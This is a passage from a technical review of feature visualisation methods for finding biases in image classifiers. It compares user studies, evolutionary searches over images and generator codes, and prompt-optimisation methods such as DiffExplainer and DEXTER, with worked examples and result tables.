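In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right. A second experiment with 23 people found a wider gap, 72% against 91%. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels that the researchers had picked for their clear visualisations gave only slightly better results than random ones, so an unlucky choice of channels does not explain why people did worse with synthetic images.

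Using photographs as the test images may give photographs an unfair advantage over synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that users want to know how a network behaves on natural images. They are right in the case of an auditor, who cares how a bias affects the network's handling of photographs. The experiment doesn't show whether synthetic images would be a better guide to a network's behaviour on unusual inputs.

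Advocates of synthetic images also claim that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. If so, the images should help people predict how a unit's response changes when part of a photograph is covered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a square in a different place on each. One square reduced the response as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still produced the higher response.

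| Experiment | Synthetic images | Photographs | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment, nine images of each extreme | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment, one strongly activating image | about 65% | 73% | not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered squares | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

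In the last experiment, people scored about seven percentage points higher with synthetic images than with no reference images, and photographs helped almost as much. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible scored 63% without any information about the unit. The researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so inattention does not explain the low scores. The covered squares had a fixed size, which may have been too coarse to isolate the feature behind a response. Even so, the result weakens the main reason for preferring synthetic images in a search for biases, because deciding whether an arm contributes to a dumbbell score requires the same kind of causal judgement as this task.

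In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the earlier test, in which people choose between two photographs, on a much larger scale, with 767 units from nine networks and more than 130,000 responses. Photographs helped more than synthetic images in every network tested with both. One of these was a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes, whose synthetic images were more useful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50 but still much less useful than photographs. Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to interpret.

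They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by keeping the same reference images but taking the test photographs from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very ends of the unit's range. Accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic reference images and also dropped sharply with photographic ones. Some drop is to be expected, since the two test photographs now differ less in how strongly they activate the unit. But a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than almost all others do. If people who have seen the most extreme examples struggle to recognise such a photograph, those examples are a poor guide to the unit's ordinary behaviour.

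The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the same data. Among 84 units of Inception-V1, people did better on units whose gradient changed direction less over the first few steps of the search. The correlation was modest (−0.36), and the measured straightness of the whole search path showed no relation to how well people did.

### Why the strongest response is often atypical

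An optimised image can excite a unit far more than any photograph does. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied gradient ascent to a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain region that responds to faces, the optimised image raised the predicted response about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. The paper cautions that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

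Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain why such extremes are unrepresentative in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Maximising returns a single image, and in a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, the image with the highest activation can be very unlike those that usually activate the unit. Adding a penalty R(x) does not solve this, because maximising f(x) − R(x) amounts to assuming that natural images have a probability proportional to exp(−R(x)) and then finding the single most probable image given the unit's response. A penalty that favours smoothness therefore yields smooth images, whatever the unit responds to.

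Their alternative is to draw samples. Among all distributions of images whose average response reaches a chosen level, they take the one closest to the distribution p(x) of natural images. The solution gives each image a probability proportional to

p(x) exp(βf(x)),

where a larger β puts more weight on strong responses. Suppose that out of 1,000 photographs, 900 give a response of 0, 99 photographs of furry dogs give 2, and one strange image gives 4. Maximising returns the strange image. With β = 1.5, about 60% of the samples show furry dogs, 27% show photographs without a response and 12% show the strange image. A viewer would conclude, correctly, that the unit usually responds to fur.

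Zhou and colleagues approximate this distribution with a diffusion model, which they steer at each denoising step with the gradient of the unit's response. They tested the method on 100 internal features of DINOv3, a large vision model. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. The human ratings averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which uses gradients to optimise a generator's prompt. All three methods reached similar activation levels. But a clear shared meaning may not be what the feature responds to, and the raters did not have to predict the features' responses to new photographs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images can hide unnatural patterns that the model responds to.

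### Newer methods and the same tests

The method of Görgün and colleagues, which matches the activations of real photographs, avoids one failure of ordinary ascent. When they fed the synthetic images back into the ResNet-50 that had guided the search, it assigned only 21% of the Fourier images and 29% of the MACO images to the intended class, compared with 99.9% of the images from their own method. For the Fourier and MACO images, raising the intended class's score had evidently raised other classes' scores even more. In their user study, participants judged how well images for internal units matched the photographic patches that activated those units most. Their method did best, but it uses such patches as the target of the optimisation, so some of the resemblance is built in. Participants did not have to predict a response, so these ratings are not comparable with the results of Borowski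 and colleagues.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports success on a version of the layer-by-layer check. Its search starts from a photograph instead of noise and follows gradients to increase the response, with a penalty for moving a chosen layer's activations away from those of the original photograph. On average, the resulting images' activations were more similar to those of natural images of the class than the natural images' activations were to one another. Without the penalty, this similarity disappeared. Because the penalty directly favours natural activations in one layer, a good result is less surprising than it would be for a method that optimised only the response.

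The method can also add features that a viewer could mistake for something the network detected in the original photograph. When the researchers raised the "school bus" output on a photograph of an iguana, the search added features of a bus, although the original iguana had suppressed that output. The researchers suggest masking the result with a heatmap of the regions that mattered in the original, but the explanation then depends on the heatmap's accuracy.

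### Using the images for exploration

Supporters of feature visualisation can reply that they never meant the images to be used alone. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the method would not give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself, and researchers commonly show synthetic images beside the photographs that most activate a unit. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend this combination, and suggest using synthetic images to explore a network but not to confirm hypotheses about it.

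There is little evidence that combining photographs with synthetic images helps more than using either alone. In the experiment with covered squares, Zimmermann and colleagues found that people shown five photographs and four synthetic images for each unit did no better than those shown only one kind. Photographs also have limits. They show lawn mowers together with grass, and Zhou and colleagues note that retrieving the top examples can return the same few extreme prototypes. They also require a collection of suitable images, which a data-free method does without.

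However, these experiments used mostly random units and scored predictions, so they did not measure how useful the images are for exploration. The defence holds for that purpose, because an auditor who generates an image for every class and finds an arm attached to a dumbbell has a suspicion worth testing, even if most of the other images are useless.

### Which faults come from gradients and which from maximising

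Many of these problems would remain if the search stopped using gradients, though critics often treat them as faults of gradient ascent. For example, finding the most activating photographs in a dataset takes no gradients. Because these photographs are natural images, they pass the layer-by-layer check almost by definition. Yet the theorem applies to them too, and they became much less helpful when Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used test photographs with less extreme activations. Conversely, the sampling method of Zhou and colleagues uses gradients but does not look for a maximum.

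| Problem | Where it comes from | Does it disappear without gradients? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patterns created when the gradient passes back through the layers | gradients | yes |
| The search needs the classifier's weights | gradients | yes |
| The best image is extreme and unlike typical photographs | maximising | no |
| Units with the same best image respond differently to other images | maximising | no |
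| The image reflects the preferences of a penalty or generator | the constraints on the search | no |
| A spurious feature and a core feature appear together | photographs or a generator in which they usually occur together | no |

The cause of the failed layer-by-layer check is harder to identify. *Feature Accentuation* follows gradients and still produces natural activations, so gradients alone cannot be the cause. The starting point and the constraints seem to matter more. A search restricted to photographs or realistic generated images should therefore do better on this check, whether or not it uses gradients.

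To address the problems caused by maximising itself, an auditor can measure the classifier's scores on many images that contain a suspected feature to different degrees, including images with middling scores. In the drawing above, one test with a half-covered background would distinguish unit A from unit B, and it would need only black-box access.

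## Evolutionary search over images, without gradients

Someone with black-box access could estimate a classifier's gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and recording how the score changes. But a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so each estimate would take about that many queries. A genetic algorithm instead makes random changes to many values at once and keeps the candidates that score well.

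### Selection in place of a gradient

The algorithm works on a population of candidate images:

1. Start with random candidates.
2. *Scoring:* submit each candidate to the classifier and record the score, or fitness.
3. *Selection:* choose parents, favouring those with high scores.
4. *Crossover:* build each child by taking some of its numbers from one parent and the rest from another.
5. *Mutation:* add random changes to some of the child's numbers.
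6. Replace the weaker candidates with the children and return to step 2.

An evolutionary search could maximise the response of the two-pixel unit from earlier, 4x₁ − 2x₂, with both pixels limited to values between −1 and 1. The search receives only scores, not this formula. In each generation it keeps the best two of its four candidates and adds two children.

| Generation | Candidate | Origin | (x₁, x₂) | Score |
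|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | random | (0.4, 0.2) | 1.2 |
| Start | B | random | (−0.5, −0.6) | −0.8 |
| Start | C | random | (0.1, −0.7) | 1.8 |
| Start | D | random | (−0.2, 0.5) | −1.8 |
| 1 | E | x₁ from A, x₂ from C | (0.4, −0.7) | 3.0 |
| 1 | F | x₁ from C, x₂ from A, then x₁ mutates by +0.5 | (0.6, 0.2) | 2.0 |
| 2 | G | x₁ from F, x₂ from E | (0.6, −0.7) | 3.8 |
| 2 | H | x₁ from E, x₂ from F, then x₂ mutates by −0.3 | (0.4, −0.1) | 1.8 |

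A and C survive the first round, and E and F survive the second. The best score rises from 1.8 to 3.8 in eight queries, although H scores lower than both its parents. Selection gives the search a direction, as the gradient would have. Discarding B and D moves the average of the starting population from (−0.05, −0.15) to (0.25, −0.25). This shift of (0.3, −0.1) points roughly the same way as the true gradient, (4, −2).

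### Images that fool the classifier

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved images for all of a classifier's classes at once. For each class, their algorithm stores the image that the classifier has so far given the highest probability of belonging to that class. It repeatedly mutates a randomly chosen stored image and uses the result to replace the stored image of every class in which the result scores higher.

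The experiments represented images in two ways. In the first, mutation acts directly on pixel values. In the second, a small network turns each pixel's position into a colour, so one mutation to the network can alter the whole image, and symmetrical or repeating patterns are common. The table shows the classifiers' median confidence in the evolved images.

| Classifier | What mutates | Generations | Median confidence |
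|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits | pattern network | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | pattern network | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Even the pixel search on ImageNet reached at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. The pixel images looked like static and those from the pattern networks looked like abstract patterns, and people who didn't know the class would not have recognised it in most of them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had hoped for recognisable images, because visitors to a website had already used such networks to evolve pictures of recognisable objects by choosing which images reproduced. The results differed because a classifier, rather than people, selected the images. A classifier's score rewards features that separate one class from the others, whether or not they form a whole object, so removing gradients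 does not make the result readable.

Some of the images make sense to a viewer who knows the class. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the one for "starfish" had orange and the blue of water. The blue could be a sign of bias, which would need a separate test. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tested the effect of repetition by removing some of the repeated elements from their patterns, and the classifier's confidence fell slightly in many images. The same method would work for the blue.

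Some of what the search finds is specific to one network. When two ImageNet networks differed only in their random starting weights, they gave an evolved image the same top label 64% of the time on average. AlexNet, which has a different design, agreed with GoogLeNet on only 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet. An auditor studying one classifier can treat such patterns as genuine, but they are weak evidence of what another network would learn from the training data.

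### Evolving a generator's input

XDream, a method from neuroscience, restricts the search to images that a generator can make. Each candidate is a code of 4,096 numbers, and the generator comes from the same family as the one Nguyen and colleagues searched with gradients. Xiao and Kreiman (2020) tested it on network units, using 500 generations of 20 images, or 10,000 queries per unit.

*Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019), an earlier version of the work, gives the selection rule. A code with score y becomes a parent with probability proportional to exp((y − y<sub>min</sub>)/k), where y<sub>min</sub> is the lowest score in the generation and k is half the standard deviation of the scores. For the first four candidates above, the selection probabilities would be 68% for C, 30% for A, 2% for B and less than 1% for D. Weak candidates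 keep a small chance of selection, which preserves some variety.

The evolved image for CaffeNet's "goldfish" output scored 72.42, compared with 40.55 for the best of all 1.43 million ImageNet photographs and 30.67 for the best of a random 10,000. Xiao and Kreiman repeated the test on about 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks. The evolved images significantly outscored the best photograph in every layer except the early ones of two networks. High-scoring images were not necessarily realistic; the one for "loudspeaker", for example, only had features reminiscent of loudspeakers. When Xiao and Kreiman replaced the generator with raw pixels, the search worked poorly in most layers, so the method depends heavily on the generator.

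In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used XDream on neurons in living monkeys. Researchers cannot compute a gradient for these neurons because they do not know the strengths of the brain's connections. In each generation, the monkey viewed 40 images for a tenth of a second each while electrodes recorded how strongly the neuron fired. The ten best codes survived unchanged and 30 children replaced the rest. The search ran for up to 250 generations over one to three hours.

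They ran 46 experiments on the inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area, in six monkeys. Responses to the evolved images rose significantly in 45 experiments. The strongest responses to evolved and natural reference images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the evolved image drew the stronger response in 24 of those.

Ponce and colleagues also tested whether the evolved images predict responses to photographs. They used AlexNet's internal activations to find photographs that were close to a neuron's evolved image, at an intermediate distance, or far from it. The neurons responded most to the evolved images, then to the closest photographs, and less to the others. This is some evidence that an extreme image can help predict how a neuron responds to ordinary ones, but it is coarse because it compares the averages of three groups of photographs and the ranking relies on AlexNet's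 measure of similarity.

### Comparisons with gradients

It is less clear how much a search loses by giving up gradients. Xiao and Kreiman compared the genetic algorithm with two methods that estimate a search direction from the scores of small random changes. Both did better than the genetic algorithm in late layers and worse in early ones. When random noise made the scores vary as a neuron's responses do, the genetic algorithm was usually as good or better. But all three methods use only scores, so the comparison does not include a search that uses true gradients.

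Ponce and colleagues report that their evolved images excited neurons more than images optimised on network models of those neurons, though errors in the models may have weakened the model-based images. *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI* (2020) compares the two kinds of search more directly, on a classifier of facial expressions. Evolutionary search over a generator's codes converged faster than gradient descent and did not get stuck in poor solutions. The paper attributes this partly to the search's many starting points, which a gradient method could also use. But on raw ImageNet pixels, evolutionary search achieved a median confidence far below what gradient ascent could reach. Evolution seems competitive when a generator has already narrowed the search space.

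### CMA-ES

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) samples each generation of codes from a Gaussian distribution instead of breeding them from parents. It ranks the codes by score and moves the distribution's mean to a weighted average of the best. It then adjusts the distribution's width according to how far the mean has recently moved, and its shape (the covariance matrix) according to which directions have led to better scores. *Discovering new robust local search algorithms with neuro-evolution* (2025) notes that using ranks instead of raw scores makes the method more robust to noise.

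Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, compared twelve gradient-free optimisers on network units, allowing each 3,000 queries. On average, CMA-ES reached 70% of the highest activation that any run had found for the unit, and random sampling reached 14%. In a second test, CMA-ES reached activations 67% higher on average than the genetic algorithm from the monkey experiments, with a lead of 96% without noise and 46% with heavy noise. In two monkeys, a faster variant of CMA-ES beat the genetic algorithm by 44% in the twelve experiments where at least one method raised the neuron's firing.

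Adapting the shape of the cloud, which gives the method its name, contributed almost nothing. The 3,000 queries gave too little information to estimate a shape in 4,096 dimensions, so the cloud stayed almost perfectly round. Wang and Ponce attribute the method's success to local search with shrinking steps. In this generator, the direction of a code determines the pattern and its length mainly affects the contrast. As the codes grew longer during the search, a step of the same size turned them through a smaller angle and changed the image less. To test this explanation, they built an optimiser that keeps the length fixed and reduces the angle on a schedule. It beat the faster CMA-ES variant by about 7% overall, though it had no clear advantage with noisy scores.

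A classifier normally returns the same score each time it receives the same image, so an auditor can expect results closer to the noise-free ones. Thousands of queries per class may still be impractical if a service charges for each query or limits their number.

### What the generator leaves out

Even a better optimiser can find only images that the generator can make. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two CMA-ES searches in parallel for the same neurons, each with a different generator. DeePSim, the generator family behind XDream, tends to produce textures and fragments, while BigGAN produces photorealistic images centred on an object. A search counted as successful if the neuron's firing rose significantly.

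| Visual area | Successes with DeePSim | Successes with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (earliest) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 (intermediate) | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

A researcher using only BigGAN might have concluded that the V1 neurons had no preference. The two generators also differ in architecture and training, so the experiment does not show which difference matters. In artificial networks, DeePSim produced higher activations than BigGAN in every layer tested, including the class-score layer. Restricting a search to realistic images may therefore hide some of what a classifier responds to.

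When both searches succeeded, their images could suggest different explanations. For one neuron, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass. The two images excited the neuron about equally, and both contained a curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in the BigGAN image. If this had been a unit in a classifier, an auditor with only the BigGAN image could have reported that it responded to birds or was biased towards grass. It is useful to run the search with two generators and look for features the results share, but generators trained on similar photographs may add the same background.

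Generators can also introduce artefacts. Some of the images that Ponce and colleagues evolved had a patch with a characteristic shape to the right of centre. The same patch appeared in simulated searches, and the researchers traced it to a fault in the generator.

### From pictures to biases

Even after a successful search, someone still has to describe the resulting image in words. Searches on one neuron repeatedly produced a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Among photographs, the neuron responded most strongly to monkeys' faces and torsos, which few people would have guessed from the evolved image alone. Ponce and colleagues tried to describe the evolved images by looking up the ImageNet labels of the photographs closest to each one. For a group of face-preferring neurons, the labels included "macaque", "toy terrier" and "Windsor tie". The ties appeared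 because those photographs also contain faces and bodies, so a label found this way can name the wrong part of the image.

Like Geirhos and colleagues, Xiao and Kreiman treat the best image as a source of hypotheses to test. They also note that the search scores thousands of related images, which produce a wide range of responses. An auditor could use the intermediate images to see how the score varies. However, many features change together from one image to the next, so to test the effect of water, the auditor would still need to compare images with and without it while keeping the bird the same.

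Little published work uses these searches to find biases in classifiers. The closest studies look for errors. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) describes a genetic algorithm that alters a generator's codes until a classifier mislabels the image, and *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) applies a similar search to attack classifiers. Both return images that cause mistakes, but neither identifies an attribute that the mistakes share. The facial-expression study aims to explain a classifier, but its explanations are example faces. A code of 4,096 numbers has no part labelled "water" or "grass", so the search cannot produce a verbal description of a bias. If the candidates are written prompts instead, each one comes with a description that an auditor can test.

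## DiffExplainer and DEXTER: optimising an image generator's prompt with gradients

DiffExplainer and DEXTER search for a prompt that makes a text-to-image generator produce images with high classifier scores. Both still use gradients, which pass from the score back through the classifier and the generator to the prompt, so an auditor needs the classifier's weights.

### DiffExplainer's objective

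Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, searched over the prompt of a latent diffusion model, the kind of generator behind Stable Diffusion. Let t be the prompt, written as a list of vectors, and let z be the random noise from which the generator starts. G(t, z) is the resulting image, and f is the response of the unit under study. The aim is to find

t* = argmax<sub>t</sub> E<sub>z</sub>[f(G(t, z))],

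where E<sub>z</sub> is the average over all possible starting noise. For a class, they maximise the logarithm of its probability. They do not need a penalty R(x), because the generator already favours realistic images. The search uses gradient ascent, but it adjusts the prompt instead of the pixels. Each step draws new random noise, generates an image, and passes the gradient back through the classifier and every denoising step to t.

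An ordinary diffusion model may take hundreds of denoising steps per image, so the gradient would require a great deal of computation. Pennisi and colleagues used a faster variant that takes fewer than ten steps.

Drawing new noise each time prevents the search from finding a prompt that works with only one noise pattern. Suppose prompt A gives a "bee" probability of 0.95 with one noise pattern but 0.20 with three others, while prompt B gives 0.70 with all four. A search that always used the first pattern would choose A, although A averages only 0.39 across the four. Pennisi and colleagues found that prompts optimised for fixed noise no longer produced varied images when the noise changed.

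The result is a soft prompt, a prompt made of freely adjustable vectors. The generator's text encoder stores one vector for each word or part of a word in its vocabulary, and a hard prompt uses only these. The vectors in a soft prompt can take other values. If "flower" were stored as (1, 0) and "bee" as (0, 1), the search might end at (0.8, 0.7). "Flower" is the nearest word, but substituting it would change the image and perhaps the score. People can't read a soft prompt directly, so someone still has to interpret the images.

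The search can combine a soft prompt with fixed words. When Pennisi and colleagues began the prompt with "a texture of" or "a shape of", the search produced textures or shapes that raised the score for the chosen class.

### Images that leave out the object

For the "bee" class of CaffeNet, DiffExplainer produced flowers without a bee. For "dog sled", it produced dogs, snow and trees, and for "flagpole", it produced the US flag. The image for "ostrich" emphasised the bird's legs. For a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes, the "padlock" image showed a wooden pattern and no padlock.

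The earlier method of Nguyen and colleagues, which used gradients to search a generator's codes, produced images of bees for the "bee" class. Pennisi and colleagues argue that the bias didn't show in these images because the generator could only reproduce its training data. Stable Diffusion has a similar limit, although it was trained on a much wider range of images. The two results are also compatible, since the flower image shows that flowers can be enough for a high "bee" score, but the classifier may respond to bees as well.

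Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, also found a link between bees and flowers, using real photographs. A classifier built from CLIP tended to mistake ants for bees when the photograph contained flowers. This makes the CaffeNet result more plausible but does not confirm it, because the classifiers are different.

### Comparison with Salient ImageNet

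Pennisi and colleagues also tried to detect spurious features automatically. They chose 90 classes from Salient ImageNet, fifteen for each number of spurious features from zero to five. For each of the five units linked to a class, they optimised a prompt to raise both the unit's response and the probability of the class, then generated ten images. Two other models located the object named by the class and outlined its pixels. If the object filled more than a set share of the image on average, they classified the unit as core, and otherwise as spurious.

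For animals and other animate classes, this method agreed with the human labels over 80% of the time when all five features were core or all five were spurious. Agreement was also high for inanimate classes of these two kinds, but fell to about 50% for classes with a mixture of core and spurious features. Pennisi and colleagues attribute the drop to the human labels, because the heatmaps shown to the crowd workers often highlighted several attributes at once.

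The 50% agreement for mixed classes is no better than chance. These classes have on average as many core as spurious features, so calling every feature core would give the same result. The search objective may be partly responsible, because all five prompts for a class also raise the probability of that class, and so may lead to similar images and the same label. That would produce high agreement when the five human labels are identical and poor agreement when they differ.

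In a user study, 100 computer science graduate students saw photographs in which the region that activated a unit was highlighted. They rated how closely a synthetic image resembled this region, from 1 (no resemblance) to 5 (strong resemblance). DiffExplainer's images averaged 3.08, compared with 2.40 for feature attack, the method in Salient ImageNet that alters an image to increase a unit's response. The difference was statistically significant, but 3.08 is only slightly above the middle of the scale.

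In a final experiment, Pennisi and colleagues planted a bias by training an age classifier on a version of FairFace in which each age group came from one ethnicity, for example East Asian for ages 20 to 29. The images DiffExplainer produced showed the planted ethnicities along with signs of age. The researchers published examples but no measurement of how often this happened. They also report that the search sometimes gets stuck and produces unclear images, depending on the random seed.

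DiffExplainer sketched a way to get readable prompts by restricting the search to a single word from the text encoder's vocabulary. The search returned "a picture of flower cluster" for "bee" in the adversarially trained ResNet-50. DEXTER develops this idea into a full method.

### DEXTER: filling in the blanks

Carnemolla and colleagues presented DEXTER at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. The method starts from an incomplete sentence such as "a picture of a ____", and BERT, a language model trained to guess hidden words, fills the gap. On its own, BERT would choose words that are common in such sentences, so DEXTER places an adjustable vector of 768 numbers in front of the sentence to change BERT's guesses. This vector is also a soft prompt, but DEXTER feeds it only to BERT, and the image generator receives real words.

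Each step of the search has the following parts:

1. BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a score for each blank.
2. A random procedure called Gumbel-softmax chooses one word per blank.
3. A table converts the chosen words from BERT's vocabulary to CLIP's, because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder.
4. Stable Diffusion generates an image in four denoising steps.
5. The classifier returns the target unit's response.
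6. The gradient passes back through all these stages and changes the 768 numbers. The weights of BERT, the generator and the classifier stay fixed.

Simply picking the word BERT scores highest is an obstacle for gradients, because a tiny change in the scores usually leaves the winner the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to each score, then computes both a hard choice (1 for the winner and 0 for the rest) and a soft version in which the words share the weight. In its usual form, the generator receives the hard choice, but the gradient is computed from the soft one. The table shows one draw with an invented vocabulary of three words.

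| Word | BERT's score | Noise | Total | Soft choice | Hard choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| human | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.59 | 1 |
| insect | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 |

The generator would receive "a picture of a human" in this step. Over many repetitions, "flower" would be drawn 63% of the time, "human" 23% and "insect" 14%, so the search keeps trying less likely words.

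BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries and CLIP's has 49,408, and the two overlap only partly. If a BERT entry has no counterpart in CLIP's vocabulary, the conversion table replaces it with zeros, which give the generator a meaningless input. Such entries do not lead to high scores, so the search moves away from them.

### The pseudo-label loss

In early experiments, the gradient that reached the soft prompt was too small for the search to work reliably. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a second training signal with a shorter path. For each blank, DEXTER stores a target word, or pseudo-label, which is the word with the best record so far. It then trains the soft prompt to make BERT more likely to choose that word. For a class, the total loss is

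L = −log p(class) − Σ<sub>i</sub> log s<sub>i</sub>(y<sub>i</sub>),

where p(class) is the classifier's probability for the class, y<sub>i</sub> is the pseudo-label for blank i, and s<sub>i</sub>(y<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that BERT gives to this word. The second term's gradient passes only through BERT.

A word can get a high score because of one lucky image, so DEXTER averages the first term over all the images generated with that word. The word becomes the pseudo-label only if its average loss is lower than the best value stored so far. In their conference slides, Carnemolla and colleagues illustrate the rule with the class "bee", a random starting word "human" and the prediction "flower". The table continues this example with invented probabilities.

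| Step | Word tried | Probability of "bee" | Loss | Word's average loss | Pseudo-label | Loss to beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | – | – | – | human | infinite |
| 1 | flower | 30% | 1.20 | 1.20 | flower | 1.20 |
| 2 | candle | 10% | 2.30 | 2.30 | flower | 1.20 |
| 3 | flower | 50% | 0.69 | 0.95 | flower | 0.95 |
| 4 | candle | 60% | 0.51 | 1.41 | flower | 0.95 |
| 5 | meadow | 45% | 0.80 | 0.80 | meadow | 0.80 |
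| 6 | meadow | 5% | 3.00 | 1.90 | meadow | 0.80 |

In step 4, "candle" gets the highest probability of the whole search, but it doesn't become the pseudo-label because its average includes a poor earlier result. Averaging doesn't help when a word's first image happens to score well. After step 6, "meadow" has a worse average than "flower" but remains the pseudo-label, because the rule never raises the loss that a word must beat. "Flower" can become the pseudo-label again only if its average falls below 0.80.

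Carnemolla and colleagues measured the effect of this loss on 30 Salient ImageNet classes, using the adversarially trained ResNet-50. All five labelled features were spurious in 15 of the classes and core in the other 15. For each class, they generated 100 images from the final prompt and counted how many the classifier assigned to that class.

| Prompt | Without the pseudo-label loss | With the pseudo-label loss |
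|---|---|---|
| One blank | 23.73% | 43.93% |
| Several blanks | 11.83% | 75.43% |

Longer prompts did better than single words only with the extra loss. Without it, they did worse, perhaps because the search had to choose several words at once from a very weak signal. Adding more adjustable vectors in front of the sentence did not help either. In a test on eight classes, the success rate fell from 87.75% with one vector to 44.50% with ten.

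### What DEXTER adds to the class name

An auditor could simply prompt the generator with "a picture of a" and the class name. The table compares this prompt with DEXTER's prompts and two other kinds, using the same 30 classes and the same count.

| Prompt | Classes with only spurious features | Classes with only core features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1% | 86.4% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2% | 78.5% |
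| Captions obtained from DiffExplainer | 33.2% | 47.7% |
| DEXTER | 63.0% | 87.9% |

DEXTER gains about 20 percentage points over the class name in the spurious classes but only 1.5 in the core classes. One would expect this if DEXTER finds context that the classifier depends on. For example, a prompt that only names a snorkel may produce the object without the sea, and adding the sea could raise the score.

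However, the class name can also fail as a prompt because the generator draws the wrong thing. The classifier labelled none of the images from "A picture of a puck" as a puck, and none from "a picture of a balance beam" as a balance beam. A better prompt may help by making the generator draw the object properly, which is not evidence of a bias. The results also varied widely between classes, with standard deviations of 31 percentage points for DEXTER and 39 for the class name in the spurious group.

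In one study, 100 crowd workers compared images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with the highlighted region of a real photograph. They more often found similarities in meaning or context in DEXTER's images, and in shape, texture or colour in DiffExplainer's. DEXTER restricts its prompts to words, while DiffExplainer's soft prompts can represent patterns that have no convenient word, so an auditor looking for a dependence on texture may learn more from DiffExplainer.

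DEXTER's results also seem to depend on the classifier. For their later paper on UNBOX, Carnemolla and colleagues ran DEXTER three times on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer. The similarity between its words and the true class names averaged 0.47 for the ResNet-50 and 0.34 for the transformer, compared with 0.03 for random words. A low value is not necessarily a failure, since a classifier that depends on context should yield words about the context.

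### Testing the words by retraining

Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER's words by retraining classifiers for Waterbirds and CelebA with group DRO, using a procedure from Kim and colleagues:

1. Run DEXTER four times per class with a single blank, keeping the final word each time and excluding it from later runs.
2. Convert the words to vectors with CLIP's text encoder, and average the four vectors for each class.
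3. Convert every training image to a vector with CLIP's image encoder, and measure its similarity to each class's average.
4. If an image is closer to the words of its own class, place it in that class's usual slice. If it is closer to the words of the other class, place it in the conflicting slice.
5. Train a new classifier on these slices with group DRO, and measure its worst-group accuracy on test images with known groups.

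Suppose a training image has the label "waterbird" and a similarity of 0.24 to the landbird words but only 0.19 to the waterbird words. The procedure places it among the waterbirds on land, even though nobody has labelled its background.

| Dataset | Class | DEXTER's words |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | fence, woods, jungle, backyard |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | seas, sea, lake, harbor |
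| CelebA | blond | woman, person, head, girl |

For CelebA, they left the class of people without blond hair blank, as Kim and colleagues did. The words "woman" and "girl" point to the known gender bias, but "person" and "head" do not. All eight Waterbirds words describe a setting rather than a bird.

| Training | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
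|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.6% | 97.3% | 47.7% | 94.9% |
| Group DRO with true group labels | 89.9% | 91.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Group DRO with the keywords of Kim and colleagues | 90.7% | 92.1% | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| Group DRO with DEXTER's words | 90.5% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.7% |

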